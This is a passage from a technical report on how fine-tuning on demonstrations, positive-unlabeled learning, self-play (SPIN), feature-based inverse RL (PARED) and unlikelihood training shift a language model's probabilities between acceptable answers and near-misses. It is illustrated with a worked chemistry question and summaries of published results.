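Labelled positives give the first term. The second seems to require labelled negatives, but the pool is a mixture of the two kinds, so

share of the pool it accepts = π × (share of positives it accepts) + (1 − π) × (share of negatives it accepts).

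Rearranging gives the missing term:

(1 − π) × (share of negatives it accepts) = share of the pool it accepts − π × (share of positives it accepts).

The same subtraction works for the smooth losses used to train neural networks.

Suppose the pool holds 1,000 of the untrained model's answers to the compound question: 400 table salt, 200 carbon dioxide, 300 salt water and 100 about the piano. Table salt and carbon dioxide are acceptable, so the acceptable share π is 0.6. The labelled positives are a random sample of the acceptable answers, so two thirds are table salt and one third are carbon dioxide. A poor classifier that accepts table salt and salt water rejects a third of the positives, which adds 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.20 to the error. It accepts 0.70 of the pool and two thirds of the positives, so the negative term is 0.70 − 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.30. This equals the share of salt water answers in the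 pool, even though nobody labelled any of them as wrong.

With real data, the subtraction can give a negative number, even though an error rate can't be negative. Long responses are almost never identical, so a large network can memorise the labelled positives, accept those and reject everything in the pool. Its first term is 0 and its second is 0 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.6, so this useless classifier scores better than a perfect one. Kiryo and colleagues replace the second term with zero whenever it is negative, which gives the memorising network the same score as a perfect classifier. Their algorithm trains on small batches, and when the second term drops too far on one, it takes a step in the opposite direction to undo some of the memorising.

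They tested this on images of handwritten digits, with even digits as positives. The network had 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabeled images. Without the correction, its error on new images was lower at the start of training than that of a network trained on 100 positives and 50 labelled negatives, but higher by the end. With the correction, its final error was the lowest of the three. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) builds on the corrected estimator to handle rare positives and unlabeled positives that are hard to tell from negatives, the counterpart of the near-miss problem.

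### The share of positives and the random draw

The calculation needs π, and a large error in it can change which classifier looks best. Assuming too low a share favours over-refusal. If the developer assumes π = 0.2 for the pool above, a classifier that accepts exactly the two correct answers gets an estimated error of 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, while one that rejects everything gets only 0.20. Assuming too high a share favours violations. With π = 0.9, a classifier that accepts salt water along with the two correct answers gets 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 and looks perfect.

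Smaller errors in the assumed share of positives do less damage. Kiryo and colleagues tested their method on four data sets with estimates of this share ranging from 20% too low to 20% too high. Underestimates did more harm than overestimates, and on one set of photographs the highest estimate gave the best result. The researchers suggest that overestimating the share counteracts some of the remaining memorisation.

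Researchers can estimate π from the positives and the pool only by making a further assumption. The data determine the largest possible value of π, but smaller values fit equally well if some unacceptable responses look exactly like acceptable ones. Researchers rule out the smaller values by assuming that some recognisable kind of response is always acceptable.

The labelled positives must also be a random draw from all the positives. Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, describe two ways to meet this requirement: either someone samples the positives independently of the pool, or every positive in the pool has the same chance of getting a label. Demonstrations for a language model may satisfy neither condition, since annotators write the answers that come to mind. The table shows the corrected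 estimate, with π = 0.6, if annotators always write "table salt".

| The classifier accepts | True error | Estimate from randomly drawn positives | Estimate if every positive says table salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table salt, carbon dioxide | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Table salt only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Table salt, "is playing the piano" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Table salt, salt water | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

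With randomly drawn positives, every estimate is correct. With the skewed demonstrations, the first three classifiers tie, and only the classifier that accepts salt water scores worse. Without the correction, the estimate for "table salt only" would be −0.20, so that classifier alone would score best. In practice, a classifier might generalise from table salt to carbon dioxide because both are compounds, but that would come from its pretraining, not from the positive-unlabeled method.

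### When unlabeled data beat labelled violations

Niu and colleagues asked when a pool of unlabeled data is worth more than a set of labelled negatives. They compared upper limits on the error of classifiers trained each way. With n₊ labelled positives, n₋ labelled negatives and nᵤ unlabeled examples, the limit for positive-unlabeled learning is lower when

π/√n₊ + 1/√nᵤ < (1 − π)/√n₋.

With π = 0.6, 1,000 demonstrations and 10,000 unlabeled responses, the left side is 0.019 + 0.010 = 0.029, and the right side is larger when there are at most 190 labelled violations. An unlimited supply of unlabeled responses would raise that limit only to 444, because the estimate of the negative term also uses the demonstrations, whose sampling error remains. Unlabeled data can therefore replace only a small set of labelled violations.

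Comparing the upper limits predicted actual errors fairly well here, although such a comparison need not. In a simulation with 45 positives, 5 negatives and between 5 and 200 unlabeled points, the two methods' error rates crossed at nearly the point the formula gives. Tests on nine standard data sets also broadly agreed with the formula.

The formula treats labelled negatives as random draws from the unacceptable responses, so it does not cover a developer who deliberately collects near-misses. That developer would presumably need fewer negatives to locate the boundary where it matters.

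### Rewards learned from demonstrations

When the learner is a model that generates its own behaviour, it can easily produce as many unlabeled samples as the developer wants. The developer still has to decide what to assume about those samples.

In robotics, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) treats all of the agent's behaviour as bad. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. This works well while the agent is unskilled. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, pointed out that a competent agent often succeeds at the task, and the discriminator must then learn to classify those successes as failures, which it can do only by using irrelevant details such as the lighting. Xu and Denil instead treated the agent's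 behaviour as an unlabeled mixture of success and failure, and trained the discriminator with Kiryo and colleagues' corrected estimate.

They compared the methods on three simulated tasks: making a two-legged figure walk, lifting a banana-shaped object with a robot arm, and stacking one cube on another. The discriminator received only camera images and had 50 expert demonstrations for each of the first two tasks and 200 for stacking. All the methods came close to the expert at walking. At lifting, plain GAIL failed from the start. A version with heavily altered images (random crops, flips and colour changes) did better, but only the corrected positive-unlabeled version came close to the expert. At stacking, the corrected version beat GAIL by a wide margin but did not reach the best possible performance.

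Xu and Denil found further support for the explanation when they tested the discriminators on held-back expert demonstrations during training on the lifting task. GAIL's discriminator classified fewer and fewer of these as successes while still accepting the demonstrations it had trained on, so its boundary had shrunk around the training examples. The positive-unlabeled discriminator accepted all the held-back demonstrations throughout.

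The result depended on the assumed share of successes. On the lifting task, 0.5 worked best of the values Xu and Denil tried. The discriminator classified everything as failure when the value was low and everything as success when it was high, as expected from the arithmetic for the compound question. Xu and Denil kept the share fixed during training, which they acknowledge is not strictly correct because the true share rises as the agent improves. They also note that the method sets how much of the unlabeled behaviour should count as success, but which behaviour counts depends on the network's own tendencies.

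### Self-play fine-tuning and the model's own samples as negatives

The best-known version for language models goes back to treating samples as bad. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with a model that has already been through SFT. In each round of their method, SPIN, the current model writes a response y′ to every prompt x in the SFT data. Training then favours the demonstration y over y′ by lowering the loss

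log(1 + exp(−λ[log(p(y|x)/p_old(y|x)) − log(p(y′|x)/p_old(y′|x))])),

where p is the model in training, p_old is the model at the start of the round, and λ sets the strength of the pull back towards p_old. The loss has the same form as the one in DPO, but SPIN needs no judge, because it always treats the demonstration as the better response.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 50,000 of the 200,000 prompts it had already seen in SFT. Over four rounds, its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, and later gains shrank towards zero. Further SFT on the same data added less than one point. After the first round, the model did about as well as one trained by DPO on roughly 62,000 preference pairs that GPT-4 had judged, and after the second it did better. In one example, about how people in Southampton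 get to work, the original model invented exact percentages for cars, bikes and walking. After training, it described the options without figures, as the demonstration did.

Under ideal conditions, Chen and colleagues prove, each round produces the model

p_new(y|x) ∝ p_old(y|x) × (p_data(y|x)/p_old(y|x))^(1/λ),

where p_data is the distribution of the demonstrations. The ratio in brackets is the one from Steinwart, Hush and Scovel's analysis, with the model's previous version as the background. A response gains probability if it is more common among the demonstrations than among the model's samples, and loses probability if it is less common. Whether it is acceptable makes no difference. Training stops when the model reproduces the distribution of the demonstrations, which is also where the SFT loss is lowest. The samples therefore supply no information about which responses are acceptable.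 They do reveal which responses the model currently overproduces, and this may explain why SPIN gained more from the old data than further SFT did.

The problem arises when a sample is acceptable but differs from the demonstration. Suppose table salt is the only demonstration for the earlier compound question, and each of 100 samples from the untrained model is paired with it. In 40 pairs both responses are table salt, so the two parts of the loss cancel and the pair has no effect. Of the other 60 pairs, 30 lower the probability of salt water, 10 lower that of the piano, and 20, a third of the pairs that have an effect, lower that of carbon dioxide, which is a correct answer.

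As the model improves, a smaller share of the pairs push down wrong answers. Suppose the model has reached the tight bound described at the start, with a probability of 0.66 on table salt, 0.33 on carbon dioxide and 0.01 on the two wrong answers together. Of 100 new pairs, 66 have no effect, 33 push down carbon dioxide, which is also a correct answer, and one pushes down a wrong answer. Another round of training on this prompt would turn the tight bound into a narrow one.

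If the prompt had many demonstrations, in the same proportions as the model's answers, the pushes would cancel, because training would favour table salt over carbon dioxide as often as the reverse. But SFT data usually have one response per prompt. Similar prompts may still produce some cancelling, but this isn't guaranteed for any particular answer.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that for many prompts the demonstration may be no better than the model's own response, or partly worse, which makes the training signal ambiguous or wrong. They bound the reward implied by the loss so that a misleading pair can't lower a response's probability without limit. They report consistent improvements over earlier self-play methods.

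Independent reruns of SPIN suggest that repeated rounds can make a model worse. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, ran five rounds on 50,000 demonstrations. The average score on ten benchmarks peaked at 41.14 after the third round and fell to 40.62 after the fifth, about the same as the 40.65 from SFT on the same data. Between the first round and the fifth, the instruction-following score rose from 8.12 to 22.88, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 56.25 to 53.59.

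Wang, Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) do in *SPACE*. They argue that when the model's response is identical to the demonstration, the loss is constant, so any model minimises it. That is true of identical responses, but a model can match the distribution of the demonstrations and still produce a different response from the one in the data. Chen and colleagues proved that the expected loss is then lowest when the model stays as it is. Training on finite data with one demonstration per prompt, which keeps penalising good alternatives, seems a likelier cause, although neither study tested this.

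Both studies offer a more stable method. Wang, Sun and colleagues add a comparison with the original model, so the current model's sample ranks below the demonstration but above a sample from the original model. Their average rose in every round and reached 43.47. In SPACE, the model learns to classify each response separately as a demonstration or a sample, and Wang, Chen and colleagues prove that this converges stably to the distribution of the demonstrations. However, this convergence doesn't help the model deal with carbon dioxide if the demonstrations never mention it.

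### A reward limited to a few features

SPIN compares whole texts, so any difference between a demonstration and a sample can count against the sample. PARED, the method in Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal's *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), compares only eight numbers for each response: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, five numbers for the mix of topics, and the length. A simple discriminator learns to separate demonstrations from the model's samples using these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. Reinforcement learning then rewards responses that score like demonstrations, while the discriminator keeps retraining on the model's latest samples. Two acceptable answers with the same eight numbers get the same reward, even if only one appears in the demonstrations.

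In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, and the model being trained was Qwen2.5-3B. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model's responses with the original model's on 400 new prompts per audience. The win rates below exclude ties.

| Training | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1% |
| DPO without SFT, with the model's samples as rejected responses | 46.9% |
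| SFT, then reinforcement learning on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores alone | 73.8% |
| SFT, then DPO with the model's samples as rejected responses | 82.0% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% |

Imitation did more than either contrastive method on its own, and contrast with the model's samples helped most after imitation. PARED's lead over DPO could be due to chance, since their 95% intervals overlap slightly. When Google's Gemma 3-4B was trained, SFT alone had no effect (a 50.1% win rate) and adding PARED raised the win rate to 61.8%, but rewarding the two scores directly achieved 75.9%. The win rate also combines the two errors that matter here, because a model can win by committing fewer violations or by refusing less.

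Closer imitation does not fully explain the gains. When Qwen started without SFT, PARED moved its responses much closer to the demonstrations on the eight features. In the reported runs that started from an SFT model, including the one with the highest win rate, the responses moved farther from the demonstrations.

PARED also shows that a discriminator can become unreliable when its negatives go out of date. In one run, the researchers trained the discriminator on the SFT model's samples and then froze it. Its weights tended to give longer responses higher scores. During reinforcement learning, the average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator nearly always rated the model's responses as more expert-like than the demonstrations, and the win rate was 58.1%. When the researchers kept retraining the discriminator on new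 samples, responses stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate was 85.8%. Without length among the features, freezing made little difference to the win rate (83.7% against 84.6%).

The restriction that protects acceptable alternatives also protects near-misses. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the reward cannot teach demonstrated behaviour that the features do not capture. "Table salt" and "salt water" have about the same length and topic, so only the helpfulness score could separate them. PARED would penalise the wrong answer only if the language model that assigns this score identified salt water as a mixture.

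## How fine-tuning on demonstrations moves probability

The methods above supplement the demonstrations with unlabeled responses or with the model's own samples. Ordinary SFT uses only the demonstrations. It affects the probabilities of all other responses because probabilities must add up to 1 and because different responses share parameters.

### The loss and one update

For a prompt x with demonstration y, SFT changes the model's parameters to reduce

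loss = −log p(y|x) = −Σₗ log p(yₗ | x, y₁, …, yₗ₋₁),

where yₗ is the l-th token of the demonstration. The loss is 0 when the model gives the demonstration a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

To follow one update, suppose again that the compound question has only four possible answers: table salt (G), carbon dioxide (H), salt water (N) and the piano text (U). The model gives each answer a score z, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities by p_i = e^(z_i) / Σⱼ e^(z_j). The loss for a demonstration of table salt is then

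loss = −z_G + log(e^(z_G) + e^(z_H) + e^(z_N) + e^(z_U)).

The other three answers appear only in the second term, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. That term does not depend on which answers are right. The derivative of the loss is p_G − 1 with respect to table salt's logit and p_i with respect to each of the other logits.

An update of size 1 subtracts these derivatives from the logits. With starting probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10, table salt's logit rises by 0.60 and the others fall by 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10. The new probabilities are about 0.60, 0.14, 0.18 and 0.08. The table shows the effect of further training on the same demonstration.

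| Updates | G | H | N | U | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.605 | 0.136 | 0.184 | 0.075 | 0.259 |
| 10 | 0.928 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.047 |
| Without end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The violation rate falls quickly, but the probability of carbon dioxide, a correct answer, falls along with that of salt water. Salt water loses the larger fraction in the first update only because it started out more probable; carbon dioxide would have lost more if their starting probabilities had been swapped. Carbon dioxide stays less probable than salt water throughout training, so by the time the violation rate drops below 1%, carbon dioxide is already below 1%. On this prompt, training moves from a loose bound to a narrow one without passing through a tight one.

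An undemonstrated answer can gain probability during an update. If the demonstrated answer, table salt, started at 0.10, a wrong answer at 0.80 and a third answer at 0.10, one update would lower the wrong answer's probability so much that the third answer's would rise to 0.13. But once the demonstrated answer is the most probable, each further update lowers the probability of all the others.

More varied demonstrations would change the outcome because the SFT loss is lowest when the model reproduces their distribution. If two thirds of the demonstrations gave table salt and one third carbon dioxide, training would lead to the tight bound. Likewise, if a tenth of the demonstrations gave salt water by mistake, the model would learn to give that answer a tenth of the time.

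### How far the alternatives shrink in practice

Developers stop training long before the limit in the table, and real updates act on tokens instead of whole answers. An alternative can therefore disappear in the middle of a response. *LP-SFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had just written "Now," in an algebra solution and gave "divide", "let" and "we" a probability of one third each. Training on a demonstration that continues with "divide" lowers the probabilities of the other two, although either could begin a correct step.

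Wang, Bi and colleagues measured this loss after fine-tuning three base models on general instruction data. For each token in solutions to maths problems, they identified the alternatives that the base model had given a probability of at least 5%. SFT pushed between 3.7% and 13.3% of these alternatives below 0.1%. Most stayed above that threshold, but the losses can add up over a long answer with many branching points. The count includes wrong continuations as well as right ones, since a base model also gives many wrong ones substantial probability.

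Their remedy adds a penalty for changing the relative odds among the most likely alternatives, but lets their combined probability shrink. This cut the share of lost alternatives to between 0.8% and 1.8%. It also preserved more of what the models could already do. Qwen3-14B solved 69.5% of a set of maths problems in one attempt before fine-tuning on mixed data, 51.6% after ordinary SFT and 64.2% after SFT with the penalty. However, Llama-3.1-8B did better at maths with ordinary SFT on the general instruction data than with the penalty.

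On the compound question, the penalty would keep carbon dioxide, salt water and the piano text at their original odds of 2 to 3 to 1. When table salt reached a probability of 0.94, the others would be at 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01. Carbon dioxide would keep some probability, but only in proportion to salt water, because the base model's odds do not indicate which of the two is correct.

The breadth of the demonstrations also affects how varied a model's answers are. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three lines of models, two of which went through SFT, and measured the diversity of their answers on 15 tasks. SFT on reasoning demonstrations from only two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's diversity. Further SFT of that model on data from more sources reduced the loss to 38%. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports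 that some models start out too varied and others not varied enough. In all its experiments, more demonstrations moved the model's diversity towards that of their source. Neither result establishes that the remaining variety is acceptable, since a model that alternates between answering "table salt" and "salt water" also counts as diverse.

### When responses share parameters

The calculation above assumed that each answer's logit could change independently. In a real model, the same parameters produce the logits of every response to every prompt, so an update that raises one response's logit usually changes others.

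*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes the effect that training on one response has on another as the product of several factors. One is the gap between the model's current prediction and the demonstration, which is the derivative used above. Another, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly a parameter change that moves the logits of one response also moves those of another. In the paper's example, training a network that reads handwritten digits on a picture of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for pictures of a 9, because the network represents the two digits similarly.

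Suppose two of the four answers are similar enough that 90% of any push on one logit carries over to the other. Table salt and salt water might be similar because they share a word, or table salt and carbon dioxide because both are compounds. The table shows one update of size 1 in each case.

| Similar answers | G | H | N | U | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.605 | 0.136 | 0.184 | 0.075 | 0.259 |
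| Table salt and salt water | 0.467 | 0.137 | 0.320 | 0.076 | 0.396 |
| Table salt and carbon dioxide | 0.506 | 0.234 | 0.185 | 0.075 | 0.260 |

If the model groups answers by wording, demonstrating the correct answer also makes the near-miss more likely, and the violation rate hardly changes. If it groups them by the property that makes them correct, "carbon dioxide" becomes more likely even though nobody demonstrated it, and training moves towards a tight bound. The demonstration is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on what the model learned to treat as similar during pretraining.

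Ren and Sutherland tracked these movements in two families of small models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They ran SFT on the preferred responses from 5,000 preference pairs and regularly measured the log-probability of other responses to 500 of the same prompts. The log-probabilities of rejected responses and of ChatGPT's rephrasings of the preferred ones rose slightly at first and then fell. Those of random strings of words, which resemble no demonstration, fell throughout. This fits the formula, because the gap between prediction and demonstration is large early in training, so each update strongly raises the probability of similar responses. As the gap closes, this effect weakens, and everything other than the demonstrations becomes less likely because probabilities must add up to 1.

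The probability of correct answers to other training questions kept rising throughout training, even when they were paired with the wrong question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is one way SFT produces false statements, with the model using facts from one demonstration to answer an unrelated prompt. Such an answer is a near-miss created by positive-only data, since it is fluent and in the right style but wrong. The measured log-probabilities were mostly below −100, so the model would practically never produce these exact texts, but they matter because the probabilities of many similar responses presumably move with theirs.

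When Ren and Sutherland trained a model on one kind of response and measured the effect on others, the model treated all of ChatGPT's responses as very similar, however much they differed in meaning. This is some evidence that shared style mattered more than shared content, at least in the small models they tested.

*ORPO* (2024) found a larger spill-over in OPT-350M, another small model. During SFT on only the preferred responses, the log-probability of the rejected responses also rose, and sometimes exceeded that of the preferred ones. This is limited evidence of looseness, because a rejected response is often acceptable and just worse than the preferred one. The school science questions avoid this ambiguity because their wrong options are actually wrong. On those questions, Hamdan and Yuret found that SFT on correct answers barely lowered the likelihood of plausible wrong answers.

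### When maximum likelihood fails

Minimising the SFT loss is an instance of maximum likelihood, which picks the candidate model that gives the demonstrations the highest probability. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether this is a good way to learn when prompts have many correct answers. In their setting, the learner has a list of candidate standards, each specifying the correct answers to every prompt. One standard is the true one, and every demonstration is correct under it. The learner succeeds on a new prompt by giving any answer that is correct under the true standard.

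They first allow every model that keeps to one of the candidate standards. In the earlier example, the strict standard is "correct answers" and the lax one is "answers that sound correct". If the strict one is true, a model can still copy the demonstrations on the training prompts and give plausible but wrong answers everywhere else. It keeps to the lax standard and assigns the demonstrations the highest possible probability, so maximum likelihood ranks it equal to a model that is always right. If nearly all prompts are new, its accuracy is close to zero. SFT won't necessarily produce such a model, because pretraining, unlike the loss, favours some of the tied models over others.

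An obvious repair is to allow just one model per standard, which divides its probability equally among the answers that standard accepts. In the example above this works, because the strict standard has fewer answers to share the probability among and so fits the demonstrations better. But the repair fails when the standards overlap without one containing the other. On the compound question, suppose that the candidates are:

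- Standard A, which accepts "table salt" and "salt water"
- Standard B, which accepts "table salt", "carbon dioxide" and "water"

B is true, and the demonstrator always answers "table salt". The model for A gives each demonstration a probability of 1/2, and the model for B gives it 1/3. After ten demonstrations, the likelihoods are 1/1,024 and 1/59,049. Maximum likelihood therefore selects A, whose likelihood is about 58 times that of B, and further demonstrations widen the gap. The chosen model answers "salt water" half the time. In Joshi and colleagues' general version, A accepts s answers, B accepts s + 1, and they share only one, so the chosen model is right 1/s of the time. With s = 100, it is wrong 99% of the time after any number of correct demonstrations.

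A language model does not have to split its probability equally, so it could put all of it on "table salt" and be right on this prompt. That freedom brings back the first failure on new prompts. Maximum likelihood needs a short list of possible demonstrators, one of which matches the real one. Joshi and colleagues show that its error is then at most proportional to the logarithm of the list's length, divided by the number of demonstrations. A short list of standards does not guarantee a short list of demonstrators. With 1,000 prompts and two correct answers to each, a single standard allows 2^1000 ways to choose one answer per prompt.

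### A learner that succeeds with the same demonstrations

Table salt is correct under both A and B, so a learner that gave that answer would be right without knowing which standard is true. A learner can generalise this by majority vote, dropping every standard that rejects a demonstration and giving the answer that most of the remaining standards accept. If they all accept some answer, the learner gives such an answer. Otherwise, the next demonstration must eliminate at least one of them. With |R| candidate standards, the learner therefore makes at most |R| − 1 mistakes, but it can make nearly half that many.

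Joshi and colleagues obtain a far better result by weighting the votes. Each standard starts with weight 1. For each prompt, the learner gives the answer whose supporters have the greatest total weight. It then sees a demonstration, though nobody tells it whether its own answer was right, and adjusts the weight of each standard as follows:

- to zero, if the standard rejects the demonstration
- to twice its value, if the standard accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer
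- not at all, if the standard accepts both

Suppose there are 101 candidate standards, of which one is strict and true and 100 are lax. Every prompt has a correct answer, which the demonstrator gives, and a tempting wrong one. All the lax standards accept the wrong answer, and all but two of those remaining also accept the correct one, with a different two rejecting it each time. If each standard votes for every answer it accepts, the wrong answer gets 100 votes on the first prompt and the correct one gets 99. The demonstration eliminates the two lax standards that rejected the correct answer, so the next vote is 98 to 97. A majority vote makes 50 mistakes in total before all the lax standards are eliminated.

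With weights, the strict standard counts double after the first mistake, so the second vote is tied at 98. If the learner breaks the tie the wrong way, the strict standard's weight becomes 4. The correct answer then wins the third vote 98 to 96 and every vote after that, so the learner makes at most two mistakes.

The general proof compares the standards that accept only the learner's answer with those that accept only the demonstration. The learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstration, and standards that accept both count equally towards each, so the first group weighs at least as much as the second. The update removes the first group and doubles the weight of the second, so the total never rises above its starting value of |R|. The true standard never loses weight, and its weight doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed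 |R|, so M is at most log₂|R|. With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes.

To turn this into a model for new prompts, the learner runs through the demonstrations once. For each new prompt, it then picks a random point in that run and answers as it would have at that point. The number of demonstrations needed for an error rate of ε grows in proportion to log|R|/ε, plus a term for how confident the developer wants to be. Increasing the number of candidate standards, |R|, from a thousand to a million only doubles the first term.

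The guarantee limits violations but does not ensure breadth. The learner needs only one correct answer per prompt, so it need not keep carbon dioxide available once table salt wins the vote. Joshi and colleagues consider one correct answer the right goal because users mostly need only one. By this report's standard, the resulting bound on acceptable behaviour could still be narrow.

It is also far from practical, because a direct implementation stores a weight for every candidate. If each candidate is a setting of a neural network's parameters, the number of candidates grows exponentially with the size of the network. Joshi and colleagues leave open how to make it efficient for language models and how to use a pretrained model to build the list of standards.

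Learning can take more demonstrations when the demonstrator is imperfect. Suppose a demonstrator chooses the better of two answers 52% of the time. A learner that gives one answer needs thousands of demonstrations to find out which answer the demonstrator slightly favours, and so to do about as well. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that, for any such learner, the number of demonstrations needed to perform within ε of the demonstrator can grow as 1/ε². If the learner may give two answers and only the better one counts, it can offer both, and the growth falls to 1/ε. Giving two answers helps a programmer who can test two programs, but not a user who reads a single reply.

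### Looseness from the data and looseness from the loss

On the question with standards A and B, maximum likelihood over equal-share models gives a violation rate of 50%, while the weighted vote gives 0% from the same demonstrations. The 50% rate came from the combination of the loss and the set of models being fitted. The demonstrations were sufficient for acceptable behaviour, even though they could not be used to determine which standard was true.

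In other cases, no learner can do well with demonstrations alone. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers. It could describe a helpdesk where the possible replies to each ticket are "contact support" and two specific fixes. Under most of the candidate standards, "contact support" and exactly one of the fixes are acceptable for each ticket, and the acceptable fix varies between tickets without any pattern. Under the one remaining standard, both fixes are always acceptable and "contact support" never is.

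If the demonstrator always gives a fix, the demonstrations fit both kinds of standard. On a new ticket, "contact support" is wrong under the remaining standard, and under the others, a chosen fix has only an even chance of being right. More demonstrations do not help, because the right fix for one ticket doesn't help predict the right fix for the next. The learner needs only one graded answer, to find out whether "contact support" is acceptable. If it is, the learner can always give that reply, and if not, either fix will do. Joshi and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply, because the fixes follow no pattern and the list of possible standards is therefore infinite.

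Even when demonstrations are enough in principle, learning from them can take a large number. For a finite set of possible answers, of which at most ℓ are correct for any prompt, Hanneke and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed to reach error ε can grow as fast as 1/ε^ℓ. With full lists of correct answers, or with grades for the learner's own answers, the number needed grows only as 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. When ℓ is 3, halving the error can take eight times as many demonstrations but only about twice as many grades. These are worst cases, which may never arise for a pretrained model that already rules out most standards of correctness.

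Grading the learner's answers also helps when every candidate standard is slightly wrong. In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) consider how far the learner's mistakes exceed the number of prompts on which the best candidate misdescribes the acceptable set. With demonstrations alone, this excess can grow in proportion to the total number of prompts, even with only three candidates. If the learner also finds out whether each of its answers was acceptable, the excess grows roughly with the square root of the total, so the average excess per prompt shrinks towards zero.

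Replacing SFT with training on preference pairs changes both the data and the loss. If the violation rate falls, the rejected responses may have added information that the demonstrations lacked, or the new loss may have made better use of what the demonstrations already contained.

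## Unlikelihood training and learning from negative examples alone

When a model is trained on preference pairs, it is hard to tell whether the good or the bad response caused a change. Training on bad responses alone isolates their effect. The outcome depends on how the loss lowers the probability of bad responses and on which other responses were already likely.

### The unlikelihood loss

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, proposed a loss for tokens that are wrong in a given context. For a marked token c, it is

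loss = −log(1 − p(c)),

where p(c) is the probability the model gives that token. The loss is 0 when p(c) is 0 and grows without limit as p(c) approaches 1.

In the compound question, each answer can be treated as a single token, with salt water (N) marked as wrong. The derivative of the unlikelihood loss is then p_N with respect to salt water's logit and −p_i × p_N/(1 − p_N) with respect to the logit of each other answer i. An update of size 1 subtracts these derivatives, which lowers salt water's logit by 0.30 and raises the logits of table salt, carbon dioxide and the piano text by 0.17, 0.09 and 0.04.

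| Updates | G | H | N | U | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.466 | 0.214 | 0.218 | 0.102 | 0.320 |
| 10 | 0.657 | 0.202 | 0.057 | 0.084 | 0.141 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.006 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Without end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first update lowers the probability of salt water by 0.082, and 80% of that goes to table salt, although table salt had only 57% of the remaining probability. If the update had raised the other three logits equally, those answers would have shared the gain in proportion to their probabilities. But the loss raises the most probable answer's logit the most, so that answer gets more than its proportional share, and its lead grows with every update.

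After ten updates, SFT on "table salt" cut the violation rate to 0.047, but it also cut the probability of "carbon dioxide" to 0.025. Unlikelihood training took about a hundred updates to reach a similar violation rate, but left "carbon dioxide" at 0.11. On this question, marking the error preserved the undemonstrated correct answer much better than demonstrating the other correct answer did. Most of the remaining violations were the piano text, which nobody had marked as an error.

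This favourable result depends on table salt being the most probable of the unmarked answers. If an unmarked wrong answer had been more probable, training would have moved the probability to that answer instead.

Welleck and colleagues always combined the unlikelihood loss with ordinary training on the correct next token. If one update uses table salt as a good example and salt water as a bad one, with equal weight, the probabilities become 0.66, 0.14, 0.13 and 0.07. Carbon dioxide is already more likely than salt water, which never happened under SFT alone.

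"Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training" describes a method for reducing repetition. The researchers trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages by always choosing the most probable next word. In these continuations, 44.2% of four-word sequences were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text. The researchers first treated every word that had already appeared in the passage as a negative example, unless it was the correct next word. This reduced the duplicates to 28.3%. They then had the model write its own continuations and treated the words in repeated stretches as negative examples. After 1,500 updates, half on these continuations and half using the earlier method, duplicates fell to 5.8%. The model's accuracy at predicting the next word stayed at 39.5%, and crowdworkers preferred its text to the original model's in 82% of comparisons.

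The task suited negative examples unusually well. A program can detect repetition without human labels, and the second set of negatives came from the model's own output, so training targeted errors the model was making.

### Pushing down what is already unlikely

The unlikelihood loss is applied to individual tokens, because a whole response of several hundred tokens has a probability so close to zero that training on −log(1 − p) would hardly change the model. Researchers have often used gradient ascent, which is SFT run in reverse, to suppress whole responses. Its loss is log p, and an update of size 1 lowers the marked response's logit by 1 − p and raises each other response's logit by that other response's probability.

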